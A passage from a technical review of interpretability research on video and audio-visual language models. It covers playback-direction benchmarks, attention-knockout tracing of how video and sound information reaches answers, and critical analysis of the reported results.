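The most direct question about order is whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards, which researchers call the arrow-of-time task. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task, made of 212 three-second clips of events whose direction should be obvious, such as objects falling, explosions and people cutting things up. Each clip is shown in both directions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

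People scored 89.2%. The best model given no examples, GPT-4.1, scored 60.1%, GPT-5 scored 56.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.3%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The selection of clips also raised the human score. Matta and colleagues chose them from a larger collection that includes back-and-forth movements, and people scored only 77.6% on the full collection.

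More frames barely helped GPT-4.1, which scored 57.3% with two frames per second and 60.6% with all thirty. Most models were biased towards answering "forward", and GPT-4o gave that answer for 87% of the clips. People showed a milder form of this bias, misjudging 39% of reversed clips and 9% of forward ones in the full collection.

A model might answer "forward" because it has no usable information about order. It might also encode the order but answer from learned expectations instead, such as that snow normally falls off a roof rather than rising onto it. *Semantic Gravity*, a 2026 paper, proposes a benchmark for this second possibility. The benchmark shows physical events in both directions, so the reversed version contradicts those expectations.

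#### The encoder

Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, used Matta and colleagues' clips to find the stage at which a model loses the direction of time. They first trained probes on the output of frozen vision encoders, using about 169,000 clips from Something-Something-V2, half of them reversed.

| Encoder | How it processes frames | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Separately | 50.0% |
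| Qwen2-VL's encoder | In merged pairs | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | In merged pairs | 50.7% |
| V-JEPA, large | Together | 85.0% |
| V-JEPA, huge | Together | 88.8% |
| InternVideo2, before training with text | Together | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after training with text | Together | 49.5% |

Han and colleagues conclude that encoders need to relate frames to one another to capture direction. For DINOv2, the probe's design alone would produce the result. The probe uses a single learned query that attends to all the encoder's vectors at once, and its published formula has no mask or positional encoding. Because DINOv2 processes each frame separately, it gives the same set of vectors for a clip and its reversal. The probe must therefore give both the same answer, which is right for exactly one of them. A language model receives these vectors in order and processes them with a mask, so it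 could still work out the direction.

The Qwen encoders merge frames in pairs, so reversing a clip can change their vectors, but the probe still found no sign of the reversal. This helps answer a possible objection to Shi and colleagues' reversal test, that reversing the frames before they enter Qwen2.5-VL also swaps the two frames within each pair. If the encoder's output barely reflects that swap, most of the 15-point drop must come from the order of the pairs in the row.

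Han and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on the same clips. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B remained at 49.5% and 49.3%, even though their language models have both a mask and a time axis.

#### The projector

InternVideo2's own video-language model also stayed at 50.0%, but it uses the encoder trained with text, and the probe had already failed on that encoder's output. To test the projector separately, Han and colleagues connected the earlier version of the encoder to a language model in three ways. One was a Q-Former, a small network in which a fixed set of learned queries collects information from all frames. The other two averaged neighbouring vectors and passed the result through a two-layer network. One merged moments in time, while the other kept all 16 time steps and merged only areas of the picture.

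| Projector | 256 video tokens | 1,024 video tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | About 50% | About 50% |
| Merges moments in time | 78.8% | 91.8% |
| Keeps all 16 time steps | 92.0% | 95.1% |

With 256 tokens, keeping the time steps adds 13 points even though it leaves only a 4 by 4 grid for each moment, so detail in time helps more than detail in the picture for this task.

The Q-Former's failure is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former disrupts temporal information, but their own probe, which reached 81.1% on the same encoder, is also a learned query that collects information from all frames. A Q-Former should therefore be able to pass on the direction in principle. It may have needed more training than the single pass over the data that they gave each projector.

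#### Training with text

The probe's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 49.5% after a stage of training in which InternVideo2 learned to match videos and images with text. In the versions with and without this training, probes on individual layers can detect direction from about the fifth layer. In the text-trained version, direction becomes much harder to detect after the 25th layer, and the probe is near chance by the last layer.

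Matching with text may weaken the signal because many captions, such as "A man and a jacket", fit a clip played in either direction. The text-trained encoder still kept some information about direction, since a language model reached 73.1% from it with the projector that kept all time steps. The probe's 49.5% therefore reflects only what a simple classifier could extract.

#### Teaching the direction

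Han and colleagues then combined the earlier encoder, the time-preserving projector and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained the model on about a million general examples. It scored 50.7% on identifying playback direction. When they added forward and reversed clips to the training data, it scored 98.1%, well above human accuracy. Evidently, a model whose architecture can preserve information about direction also needs training that rewards using it.

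The model that scored 98.1% had an advantage, because some of the added clips came from Moments in Time, the collection that also supplied the test clips. In the projector experiment, the model scored 95.1% after training on Something-Something-V2 alone, so it can exceed the human score without that advantage.

Xue and colleagues changed only the training. In their method, ArrowRL, the model writes several answers to a question about a clip and one answer for the reversed clip. Each forward answer o then earns the reward

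r = S(o, o\*) + α (1 − S(o, õ))

where S is a similarity between 0 and 1, o\* is the correct answer, õ is the answer for the reversed clip, and α is 0.5. A model that writes "a hand moves some cheese" for both directions earns little from the second term, while "places" for one and "picks up" for the other earns more. If the answer for the reversed clip is already close to the correct one, the method drops the second term, because the direction probably doesn't matter for that question.

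The table shows the effect on playback direction, measured on a set of clips called ReverseFilm, and on TVBench.

| Model | Direction, before | Direction, after | TVBench, before | TVBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 50.0 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0 | 69.1 | 48.6 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 56.2 |

Qwen2-VL's gain shows that a model can learn direction without an encoder that relates many frames to one another, so the lack of one doesn't by itself explain why Qwen2-VL failed in Han and colleagues' fine-tuning. The training material may explain part of the difference, since Xue and colleagues included thousands of clips with separate captions for the forward and reversed versions. It can't explain all of it, because the same training barely improved Qwen2.5-VL's ability to tell direction.

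Recognizing playback direction is also a narrow skill. Han and colleagues' direction training raised their best model's score by 47.4 points on Matta and colleagues' clips but by only 1.2 points on TVBench, to 42.8%. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had far more general training, scored 45.2% on TVBench even though it did no better than guessing on direction. A model can recognize a reversed clip from implausible motion, such as snow rising onto a roof, but to tell whether someone took a towel before opening a door, it has to track two events that are equally plausible in either order.

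## How does what was seen reach the words of the answer?

Video tokens exchange information across frames, but the model predicts its answer at the last token. On multiple-choice questions, information from the video first moves to the question tokens, which include the answer options, in the middle layers. It then moves from the question tokens to the last token. The route is partly different for questions without answer options.

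### From the video to the question to the last token

Shi and colleagues stopped the last token of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from attending to the video, five layers at a time, and the probability of the correct answer hardly changed at any depth. When they stopped it from attending to the question tokens, the probability fell by more than 40 percentage points in the deeper layers on two of the four question formats. That loss alone is little evidence about the video, because a last token that can't attend to the question can't see the options either. But the answers do depend on the video, so if the last token doesn't need to attend to it directly, the information must arrive through the text. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the video had the largest effect around layer 15 of 28, with a drop of more than 10 points on the captioning questions.

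Kim and colleagues found the same two steps in four other models. They tested these models on the action antonym questions, averaged the effect of each knockout over blocks of five layers, and counted a block as part of the route if the answer's probability fell by more than 5%.

| Model | Layers in total | Video to question | Question to last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, video-trained | 32 | 6–20 | 16–25 |
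| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, video-trained | 40 | 6–20 | 16–30 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, video-trained | 32 | 6–20 | 11–30 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 28 | 6–20 | 21–28 |

The borders are approximate, because each knockout covered nine layers.

Gou and colleagues let the text tokens attend to the video only in the first part of the model and extended that part two layers at a time. Accuracy rose most when they extended it from 50% to 60% of the model's depth, roughly layers 14 to 17 in a 28-layer model. Extending it beyond 60% added little or no accuracy. This agrees well with the peak that Shi and colleagues found at layer 15, although the two studies used different benchmarks and mostly different models.

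In some tasks, blocking the links from the question to the last token in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the last token already holds the evidence by then, and that these late links strengthen all the options, including the wrong ones. They did not test this explanation separately.

### The correct option as a meeting point

To see which question tokens matter, Kim and colleagues divided them into those of the question itself, the correct option and the wrong option. Blocking the last token's attention to the question itself had little effect. Blocking its attention to the correct option lowered the answer's probability in the middle-to-late layers, while blocking its attention to the wrong option sometimes raised that probability. They conclude that information from the video and text is combined in the tokens of the correct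 option. In the jacket clip, the tokens of "wear jacket" would hold both the meaning of these words and the evidence for them from the frames.

Copying could explain part of this result. The answer repeats one of the options, so the last token may need the correct option's text just to copy it, even if the option's tokens carry no information from the video. In the previous step, blocking the correct option's tokens from attending to the video in the early-to-middle layers also lowered the answer's probability. Copying can't account for that, so the previous step is better evidence that information from the video reaches the answer through the option's tokens.

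The route from the video to the correct option depends on the task. For action antonyms, action sequences and scene transitions, most of the information goes there directly. For moving direction and object count, it goes first to the words of the question and then to the option. The wording is a plausible reason for the difference. The question "Which direction does the gray cube move in the video?" names the cube, but the options contain only directions, so the model needs the question to determine which object "down and to the left" describes. The options for the jacket clip describe the whole action, so the model can compare them with the video directly. One could test this explanation by naming the object in every option, as in "the gray cube moves down and to the left". If the explanation is right, more of the information should then go directly from the video to the option.

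Testa and colleagues tested the role of the options with their Italian descriptions. They used 4,800 pairs of descriptions of 100 videos, with 1,600 pairs each for spatial, causal and temporal differences. In each pair, one description is correct and the other contains a small but important error. The prompt gave the instruction "Choose the correct description" and listed both descriptions as options A and B. They then put each description in turn in the answer position and compared the probabilities of the two full sentences. They cut one part of the text off from the video in all layers at once. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points for the spatial and causal pairs.

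| Text cut off from the video | Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL, causal | LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.06 | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.31 |
| Option A | −5.00 | −7.87 | −7.87 | −8.75 |
| Option B | −2.62 | −4.87 | −6.50 | −8.50 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.75 | −15.50 | −10.63 | −12.56 |
| Answer | −0.37 | +0.25 | −1.38 | +0.19 |

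The models can answer many of the questions without the video, so these losses are a large share of what the video contributes. Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly in 81% of the causal pairs with the video and 62% without it, a difference of 19 points. Blocking attention from the whole prompt to the video lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, even though the answer tokens could still attend to every frame. In all four columns, this block removed roughly 80% to 90% of the video's contribution.

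The instruction hardly matters, as expected, since it is the same for every video and mentions nothing in it. Cutting off option A changed more decisions than cutting off option B in both models and all three sets of pairs, even though the correct description was randomly assigned to A or B. This may be because the causal mask lets option B's tokens attend to option A, which comes earlier, but not the reverse. When option B is cut off, its tokens can therefore still collect information about the video from option A.

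### When does the answer appear?

Kim and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token of their 7-billion-parameter model and tracked the probabilities of the correct and wrong options across layers. Both stayed low until about layer 20 of 32. The probability of the correct option then rose abruptly and soon dominated, without a long competition between the options. This rise began just as the transfer of information from the video to the question ended.

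The timing is consistent with the route, but it doesn't show that the model chooses its answer at layer 20. The last token may encode that choice in earlier layers, in a form the lens can't decode. The test also included only questions the model answered correctly, so the curves can't show how often a wrong option leads first.

Testa and colleagues included wrong answers, which show a different pattern for descriptions of time. In the temporal pairs they got wrong, both models favoured the correct description at first, and the wrong one overtook it only in the late layers, around layer 22 in Qwen2.5-VL. By then, little information still passes from the video to the text tokens, so the reversal might come from language processing, and the wording of these descriptions is an obvious candidate.

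### Nouns, verbs and the words for time

To find out which words in the options collect information from the video, Testa and colleagues cut off only the nouns, only the verbs or only the prepositions. Cutting off the nouns consistently had one of the largest effects on the probabilities of the descriptions, in both models and for all three kinds of pairs. In their view, nouns tie a sentence to things visible in the video. But a sentence usually contains more nouns than verbs, so cutting off all the nouns also removes more links. Cutting off the same number of tokens of each kind would give a fairer comparison. In LLaVA-OneVision, the largest losses often came from cutting off the words that differ between the two descriptions, such as "on a carpet" and "on a path".

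Verbs mattered more in the temporal pairs than in the others, which makes sense if the model has to track actions there. But when Testa and colleagues repeated the experiment with English translations of 200 pairs of each kind, nouns remained important and verbs had less effect, so the finding about verbs may depend on the language.

The results for the temporal pairs need particular caution because both models scored below chance on them when Testa and colleagues compared full sentences. The table shows how often the models chose the correct description when it contained one of three common words.

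| Word in the correct description | Pairs | Qwen2.5-VL, no video | Qwen2.5-VL, video | LLaVA-OneVision, no video | LLaVA-OneVision, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | 443 | 42% | 56% | 36% | 65% |
| Before | 115 | 82% | 70% | 75% | 40% |
| While | 523 | 12% | 13% | 25% | 17% |

Without the video, both models are strongly biased towards "before". With it, they do better on "after" and worse on "before". The average of the two rows goes from 62% to 63% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 55.5% to 52.5% for LLaVA-OneVision. The video seems to have changed the models' bias more than it improved their accuracy.

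The pairs with "while" lower the overall accuracy. Accuracy on the remaining temporal pairs is about 58% for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for LLaVA-OneVision, compared with 43% and 44% for the full set. A knockout on these pairs therefore changes a score that depends heavily on wording, so it is a poor guide to how information about time moves through the model. Subtracting the score that each sentence gets without the video would remove much of the effect of wording.

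### Words inside the video tokens

The logit lens shows that the video tokens in Kim and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model come to resemble spatial words in the early layers and temporal words from the middle layers onwards. The researchers took both lists of words from the questions, but the resemblance can't come from the questions, because the video tokens can't attend to them.

The two kinds of words also appear in different places. In the clips that Kim and colleagues show, spatial words appear early on the tokens that cover the main objects. Temporal words appear later, mostly on the remaining tokens, and seldom replace a spatial word. They still tend to be near the relevant part of the picture. For example, "sit" appears around a seated person.

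Temporal words appear at about the depth at which frames exchange information, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model builds up concepts of time there. But the temporal list includes verbs for sitting, holding and eating, which can often be recognized from a single frame, so the lens may only show that verbs appear later than nouns. Applying the lens again with the links between frames cut could separate the two explanations. Words that depend on a change should disappear, while words that describe a visible state should remain.

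Zhang and colleagues found that even the names of objects became common only in the middle-to-late layers. By then, much of the necessary information has already reached the text tokens, so the model may use that information before it resembles a word.

### Replacing an object and inserting its name

Zhang and colleagues' token replacements are better evidence of what the answer depends on. The table adds the tokens around the object and the yes-or-no questions for the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT model, which started at 100%.

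| Tokens replaced with an average token | Number | Open questions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 354 | 17.3% | 62.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 476 | 12.5% | 49.3% |
| Object and tokens up to two places away | 634 | 7.4% | 44.9% |
| Random tokens | 900 | 89.3% | 98.4% |

Zhang and colleagues write that replacing 573 object tokens caused the largest loss on open questions, 92.6 points. Their results table lists 634 tokens for this loss, including a border around the object. The figure of 573 comes from the same test on models with 34 billion parameters.

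The tokens bordering an object also matter, as the second and third rows show. Patches exchange information in the encoder, so tokens next to a towel can carry information about it. They may also cover the hand holding the towel, which helps to identify the towel.

The results for the larger models are less clear. In the video-trained 34-billion-parameter model, replacing the object's tokens lowered accuracy on open questions to 14.6%, while replacing 900 random tokens left it at 78.3%. But on yes-or-no questions, replacing just 100 random tokens lowered accuracy to 29.7%, and replacing 13 tokens with unusually long vectors lowered it to 1.8%. Because these controls lowered accuracy so much, the yes-or-no results for this model can't show where the information about the object is.

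Inserting the object's name raised the smaller model's accuracy on open questions from 17.3% to 82.9%, so text tokens can evidently use a word placed at a video token's position. This doesn't show that video tokens normally pass on words. Accuracy was still about 17 points below its original level. Zhang and colleagues infer that the picture contributes something the name lacks, though the unusual input could account for part of the gap.

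Another experiment blocked the last token from attending to the object's tokens. Doing this in all layers at once lowered the video-trained model's accuracy by 32 points, which seems to conflict with the small effect of direct links in multiple-choice questions. But doing it in only one of five groups of layers, even the earliest, still lowered accuracy by 25 to 30 points. Because the drop was large whichever group was blocked, part of it may come from the disruption itself rather than from losing information about the object.

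Blocking the last token from attending to anything except the object lowered the score by 97 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model needs the wider scene before it can use the object. But their description suggests that this also blocked the question. If the last token can't attend to the question, the model would fail even if the rest of the scene were irrelevant.

### Dropping the video after the middle layers

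If the text tokens have received the information they need by about 60% of the model's depth, the later layers should work without the video. The table compares the full models with versions in which Gou and colleagues removed all video tokens after layer 18 of 28.

| Model | Video-MME | MVBench | EgoSchema |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video, all layers | 62.4 | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-Video, video removed after layer 18 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
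| LLaVA-OneVision, all layers | 59.1 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, video removed after layer 18 | 58.2 | 57.3 | 64.4 |

No score falls by more than one point. On EgoSchema, the losses are two and four questions out of 500. Attention computation falls to 64.3% of the original. This is almost exactly 18/28 because nearly all of that computation involves video tokens.

When Shi and colleagues removed the video from layers 20 to 28 of Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on the four question formats of TempCompass and on NExT-QA changed by at most 0.2 points. This result is more relevant to questions about time than Gou and colleagues' result, because TempCompass depends on the order of frames.

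These tests also limit what we can conclude from the logit lens. If the model gives nearly the same answers without the video tokens in the late layers, then any words that become readable in those tokens only in the late layers have almost no effect on the answers. Those words may be a by-product of passing the tokens through a language model.

A long answer still has some access to the video after early removal, because each new word passes through all the layers and can attend to the stored video tokens in the first 18. But the scores above come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether detailed descriptions would get worse.

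### Keeping only the links on the route

Kim and colleagues tested the whole route at once by running the 7-billion-parameter model with only some of its links. They kept the links between frames in layers 6 to 15, those from the video to the question in layers 6 to 20, and those from the question to the last token in layers 16 to 25. They cut the direct links from the video to the last token in every layer. With the remaining 42% of links, accuracy on TVBench stayed within 0.3 points of the full model's.

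The other models trained by Kim and colleagues gave similar results. Mini-InternVL-4B scored 56.0% with all its links, 56.0% with the selected 40%, and 41.0% with random cuts. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 55.1% with all its links, 54.6% with the selected 40%, and 41.5% with random cuts.

For this larger model, the paper gives the share of links as 37%, but its counts, 14.3 million of 32.2 million, give 44%. The 14.3 million count is probably wrong. The model keeps the same layers as the smaller one for links between frames and from the video to the question, so its eight additional layers should add at most about a million links to the smaller model's 10.8 million, for a total of roughly 11.8 million, or 37%. The other three percentages match their counts, apart from rounding.

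The reduction to 42% is less drastic than it sounds. With 8 frames of 144 tokens, each layer has 580,608 links between frames, so cutting them in 22 layers removes about 12.8 million. That is 86% of the links the test removes from the 7-billion-parameter model. Earlier knockouts had shown that links between frames make little difference in late layers, where most of these cuts are made.

The test shows that the selected links are enough to preserve average accuracy on these benchmarks. This strongly supports the indirect route, because the direct links from the video to the last token were missing in all layers. The test also shows that the route isn't specific to the action antonym questions Kim and colleagues used to choose the layers. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% on LongVideoBench, down from 46.1%.

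These links are sufficient, but the full model may also send the same information through links that the test removed, and a smaller selection might work equally well. Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. The TOMATO results add little evidence for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 27.2% with all links and 23.8% with random cuts. With so small a difference, a good selection is hard to distinguish from a bad one.

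### Answers without options

All of these reduced-link scores come from multiple-choice questions, where the model can combine information from the video and text at the correct option. Kim and colleagues also tested the model without options by giving it an unfinished sentence, such as "The gray cube moves to the", and tracing how it predicted the next word. Some of the information still passed through the question, but the model combined it at the last token, which now also received information directly from the video. The probability of the right word again began to rise around layer 20.

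The direct links that the reduced-link test cuts in every layer therefore matter for open answers, so the links it keeps may not be enough for them. A fair test would select the links again using open questions and compare complete answers.

In longer answers, information also reaches later words through the words already written. Kim and colleagues asked the model open questions about videos from VCGBench, a collection of conversations about videos, and traced how information reached the verbs in its answers. For the first verb, as in "A boy swings", the information came mainly through the question. For later verbs, as in "and runs to the bases", the last token drew more on the earlier words of the answer and less on the question and the video. More of the video's information also arrived through those earlier words.

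Some of this shift would happen without any video. After "A boy swings a bat and", grammar requires another verb, and common knowledge makes "runs" likely. Cutting the last token off from these words therefore removes the beginning of the sentence along with any video information they carry. Cutting only the links from the video to the earlier words leaves the sentence intact, and the effect of this cut also grew with each verb. So the earlier words of an answer seem to carry video information that later words depend on. If so, a wrong first verb could cause errors in the rest of the answer even when the frames clearly show what happens next.

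## How do sound and picture influence one another?

When a model also receives the sound track, the question tokens can draw on both picture and sound. These may match, as when a door closes on screen and a slam follows, or conflict, as when the picture shows a helicopter and the sound is a baby crying. Whether one can change how the model represents the other depends first on the order of the tokens.

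### Sound and frames in one row

Some models take all the video tokens first, then all the sound tokens, then the text, as Jung, Jang and Chung describe in *AVCD* (2025). Others interleave video and sound tokens by time, as Qwen2.5-Omni does in two-second chunks. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), a paper on shortening such inputs, writes the interleaved sequence as [V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂, …], where Vₜ and Aₜ are the video and sound tokens of chunk t.

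In an example two-second clip, one frame comes at the start, another comes after one second, and a door slams after 0.4 seconds. The clip fills exactly one chunk, so Qwen2.5-Omni places both frames before all the sound, as they would be in blocks. The table compares this order with a finer one, in which each second of sound follows its frame. It shows what each group of tokens can attend to besides earlier tokens in the same group.

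| Tokens | Both frames first | Each frame followed by its sound |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 (0 s) | Nothing else | Nothing else |
| Sound of the first second | Frames 1 and 2 | Frame 1 |
| Frame 2 (1 s) | Frame 1 | Frame 1, sound of the first second |
| Sound of the second second | Both frames, sound of the first second | Both frames, sound of the first second |
| Question | Everything | Everything |

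The causal mask restricts attention by the order of tokens in the sequence, regardless of when the events happened. If both frames are placed before the sound, frame 2 can't take in any information about the slam, although the slam happened earlier. The slam's tokens can attend to frame 2, which comes 0.6 seconds after the slam.

The two layouts differ much more in longer videos. A one-minute video has 30 chunks, so there are 900 ways to pair the frames of one chunk with the sound of any chunk. With interleaved chunks, sound can attend to frames in 465 of these pairs, and frames can attend to sound in the other 435. With one block of frames followed by one block of sound, sound can attend to frames in all 900 pairs, and frames can never attend to sound. In that layout, sound can change the frame tokens only if the model mixes the two before the language model.

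### Matching times

A sound and its frame can be hundreds of places apart in the row, so developers also give them matching time numbers. Qwen2.5-Omni counts time in steps of 40 milliseconds from the start of the clip, so the slam gets time 10 and frame 2 gets time 25, regardless of how many tokens are between them. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses steps of 80 milliseconds and aligns sound and frames directly by their time numbers, without the fixed two-second chunks.

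Frames and sound can also have matching times when they are in separate blocks. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025) gives the example of a 120-second video sampled at one frame every two seconds, with all 60 frames placed before the sound. The time numbers of both streams increase with the clock, but those of the sound start at a higher value. If both increase at the same rate, the numbers for a frame and its sound always differ by the same amount, which a rotary encoding can represent as easily as a difference of zero.

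An earlier model, *OMCAT* (2024), tried two other ways to mark time. One inserts learned time tokens among the sound and video tokens, which lengthens the row. The other bases the rotation on elapsed time and adds no tokens. The written timestamps described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* also mark time within the row. As in Qwen3-VL, they are used because time numbers grow large in long videos. At 80 milliseconds per step, the numbers reach 7,500 after ten minutes. A later model in the series, *Qwen3.8-Omni*, followed in 2026.

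Even when sound and picture share a time number, the model may not use it. In Qwen2.5-VL, reversing the frames' time numbers hardly changed the answers, but reversing the frames themselves did change them. A similar test for sound could shift its time numbers by several seconds and leave the tokens in place. Neither of the two studies discussed next ran this test.

### Clips with the wrong sound

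In ordinary clips, a model can often guess the sound from the picture. To prevent this, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, used 250 clips with their own sound and 250 with sound from another clip. The clips came from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with written descriptions of their sounds. For the mismatched set, the researchers paired pictures and sounds whose descriptions had as little in common as possible. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, with the instruction "describe what you see and hear".

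Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with reference descriptions of the picture and the sound. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.73 for the picture and 0.82 for the sound. The average score for sound was 60% on the matching clips and 23% on the mismatched ones, a relative drop of 62%, although the paper's introduction gives "up to 56%".

Selvakumar and colleagues applied the logit lens to the sound tokens to see whether the model had usable information about the sound. The top words often named the source of the sound, such as "drill" or "horse", sometimes in Chinese. Words for actions were less consistent, and words for qualities of the sound were rare. The judge estimated how much of the reference description these words covered. The table compares this coverage with the score of the written answers on mismatched clips, for this model and two other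 open models.

| Model | Sound events readable in the sound tokens | Score of the written answer for sound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

The words can't have come from the picture, which showed something else. The gap between the columns is harder to interpret. The first column measures only how many events appear anywhere among the words from all sound tokens, while the second also penalizes invented sounds. With so many words, some will match by chance. Scoring the same words against the sound of an unrelated clip would show how many match by chance.

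The abstract places the meaning of the sound at "intermediate layers", but according to the results section it emerges in the last five of the model's 36 layers. A word that becomes readable only there has few layers left in which to affect the answer. Middle layers may well hold the same information in a form the lens can't decode, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

### Later layers favour the picture

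Selvakumar and colleagues then blocked the generated words from attending to the sound or the picture, nine layers at a time. They asked the model about either the picture or the sound. The table gives the approximate relative change in the score at the depth where the change was largest.

| Clips | Question | Sound blocked | Picture blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | What do you see? | No clear change | −10% |
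| Matching | What do you hear? | −10% | −10% |
| Mismatched | What do you see? | No clear change | −40% |
| Mismatched | What do you hear? | −50% | +50% |

When a clip's sound matched its picture, the model described the sound almost as well without access to it, presumably by guessing from the picture. When the two didn't match, blocking the picture in the final layers improved the description of the sound. Blocking the sound never improved the description of the picture.

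The knockout shows that the picture interferes with the sound. The researchers conclude that the picture actively suppresses the sound, but the interference could be simple competition. If the model can write about either a helicopter in the picture or a baby in the sound, and usually writes about the helicopter, then hiding the helicopter leaves the baby, even if the picture never weakened the signal from the sound. One could test this by measuring what the sound contributes to the vectors of the generated words with the picture present and with it blocked.

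The effect was stronger in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and weaker in MiniCPM-o 2.6. The researchers suspect that MiniCPM-o passes on information over a wider range of layers than their nine-layer window covers.

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern between sound and text in models that don't process video. They gave models a recording and a written sentence that contradicted each other, for example about whether stations were open or closed. When the contradiction came from a swapped adjective like this, Qwen2-Audio-7B followed the recording in 33% of cases. This rose to 82% when the researchers disabled the components most important for processing text, so the model still had the information from the recording.

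The order also mattered in Qwen2-Audio, which followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came last, but in only about half when the recording came last. If Qwen2.5-Omni also relies more on later tokens, it should rely more on the sound, which follows the frames in every chunk. Token order is therefore unlikely to explain why it relies more on the picture.

### Is the preference inherited?

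Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the vision-language model that an audio-visual model is built on. They had Qwen2.5-Omni describe the sound. For each word of the description, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the same frames, instruction and answer so far, but not the sound, and checked how highly it ranked the word Qwen2.5-Omni had produced.

Among the words that described sounds, 66% were Qwen2.5-VL's first choice, 19% were its second or third, and 15% ranked lower. In one clip, a helicopter flew over a city while the soundtrack contained a baby crying and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct", and these words were also Qwen2.5-VL's first choice. The correct words "child speaking" ranked lower.

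These percentages exaggerate the similarity. Qwen2.5-VL received the preceding words of the answer, and after "the sound of a helicopter", a word like "flying" is easy to predict without any video. In half of the clips, the sound also matched the picture, so a model that uses the sound and a model that guesses from the picture should often agree.

Even high agreement would not show inheritance, because two models can acquire the same habit from similar training data. InternOmni is a better comparison because its developers started from the weights of the vision-language model InternVL. 71% of InternOmni's words for sounds were InternVL's first choice. This fits inheritance, but the researchers write only that the bias "could potentially" come from the initial model or its training. A stronger test would train two audio-visual models on the same clips, one starting from a vision-language model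 and one from a text model.

### How the sound reaches the answer

*From Senses to Decisions*, the other 2026 study, uses multiple-choice questions from AV-SpeakerBench, a benchmark about people speaking in videos. Many of the questions identify a moment by picture or sound and ask about the other, for example what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket. Suharitdamrong and colleagues traced the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni and Video-SALMONN 2 Plus. They blocked seven layers at a time and measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

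In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, information from the sound reaches the last token mainly through the question tokens, as information from the frames does in models without sound. Blocking the last token from attending directly to sound and video had almost no effect. The token for the correct option's letter receives information from both sound and video, partly through the other words of the question.

How much sound and picture each contribute depends on the question. The model used both to recognize what someone said or whether a particular person spoke. It relied mainly on the video to recognize a visible action. It also did so to compare how loudly people spoke, perhaps because the options identified the speakers by their looks. The effect of blocking the video on speech recognition fell from about 10% to 4.2% when the video was sampled at one frame per second instead of two.

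Blocking the links between the sounds of different chunks had little effect on any task. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the audio encoder has already combined these sounds, whereas the frames still have to exchange information in the language model.

These averages probably include many lucky guesses, since the study traces only questions the model answered correctly. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 42.24% on the benchmark. If it picked at random among four options whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it worked out about 23 of every 100 answers and got another 19 right by chance. Almost half of the traced questions would then be lucky guesses, which would weaken any measured effect of sound or video.

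### Can a sound change a later frame?

Suppose a slam makes someone turn around two seconds later. The tokens for the frames that show the turn could carry information about the slam if they attended to its audio tokens. The question tokens could instead gather information about the slam and the turn separately and relate the two.

Among the studies covered here, only Suharitdamrong and colleagues directly measured how sound and picture influence one another, by blocking attention between them in each direction. Most of the effect came from stopping sound tokens from attending to frames, and it appeared mainly on the two speech tasks that needed both streams. Stopping frames from attending to sound had a smaller effect. This reflects only the influence of earlier sounds on later frames, because the chunk order lets frames attend only to sound from earlier chunks.

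The researchers suggest that frames gain less from sound because they can't attend to the sound in their own two-second chunk. This is plausible, since the two directions otherwise have nearly the same number of links. Training a model with the sound first in each chunk could test this explanation.

There is too little evidence to say how often a sound changes the representation of a later frame. The measurement also misses an indirect influence. If a question token takes in information about the slam in one layer, it may attend to different frames in the next, which would change the information the model takes from the frames without changing the frames' own tokens. A patching experiment could test for both effects by running the model on two clips with identical frames, one with the slam and one without, and copying either the later frame tokens or the question tokens from one run to the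 other.

### Several recordings and pictures

Some prompts contain separate pictures and recordings instead of one video. In one task from the AV-Odyssey benchmark, the model receives pictures of four instruments and must choose the one that matches a recording. The prompt usually presents the four candidates first, then the question, the item to match (the reference), and the option letters.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues found two parallel routes in these prompts:

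- The candidates and the question pass information to the reference in the middle layers, and the reference passes it to the last token.
- The letter of the correct option collects information mainly from the correct candidate and passes it to the last token.

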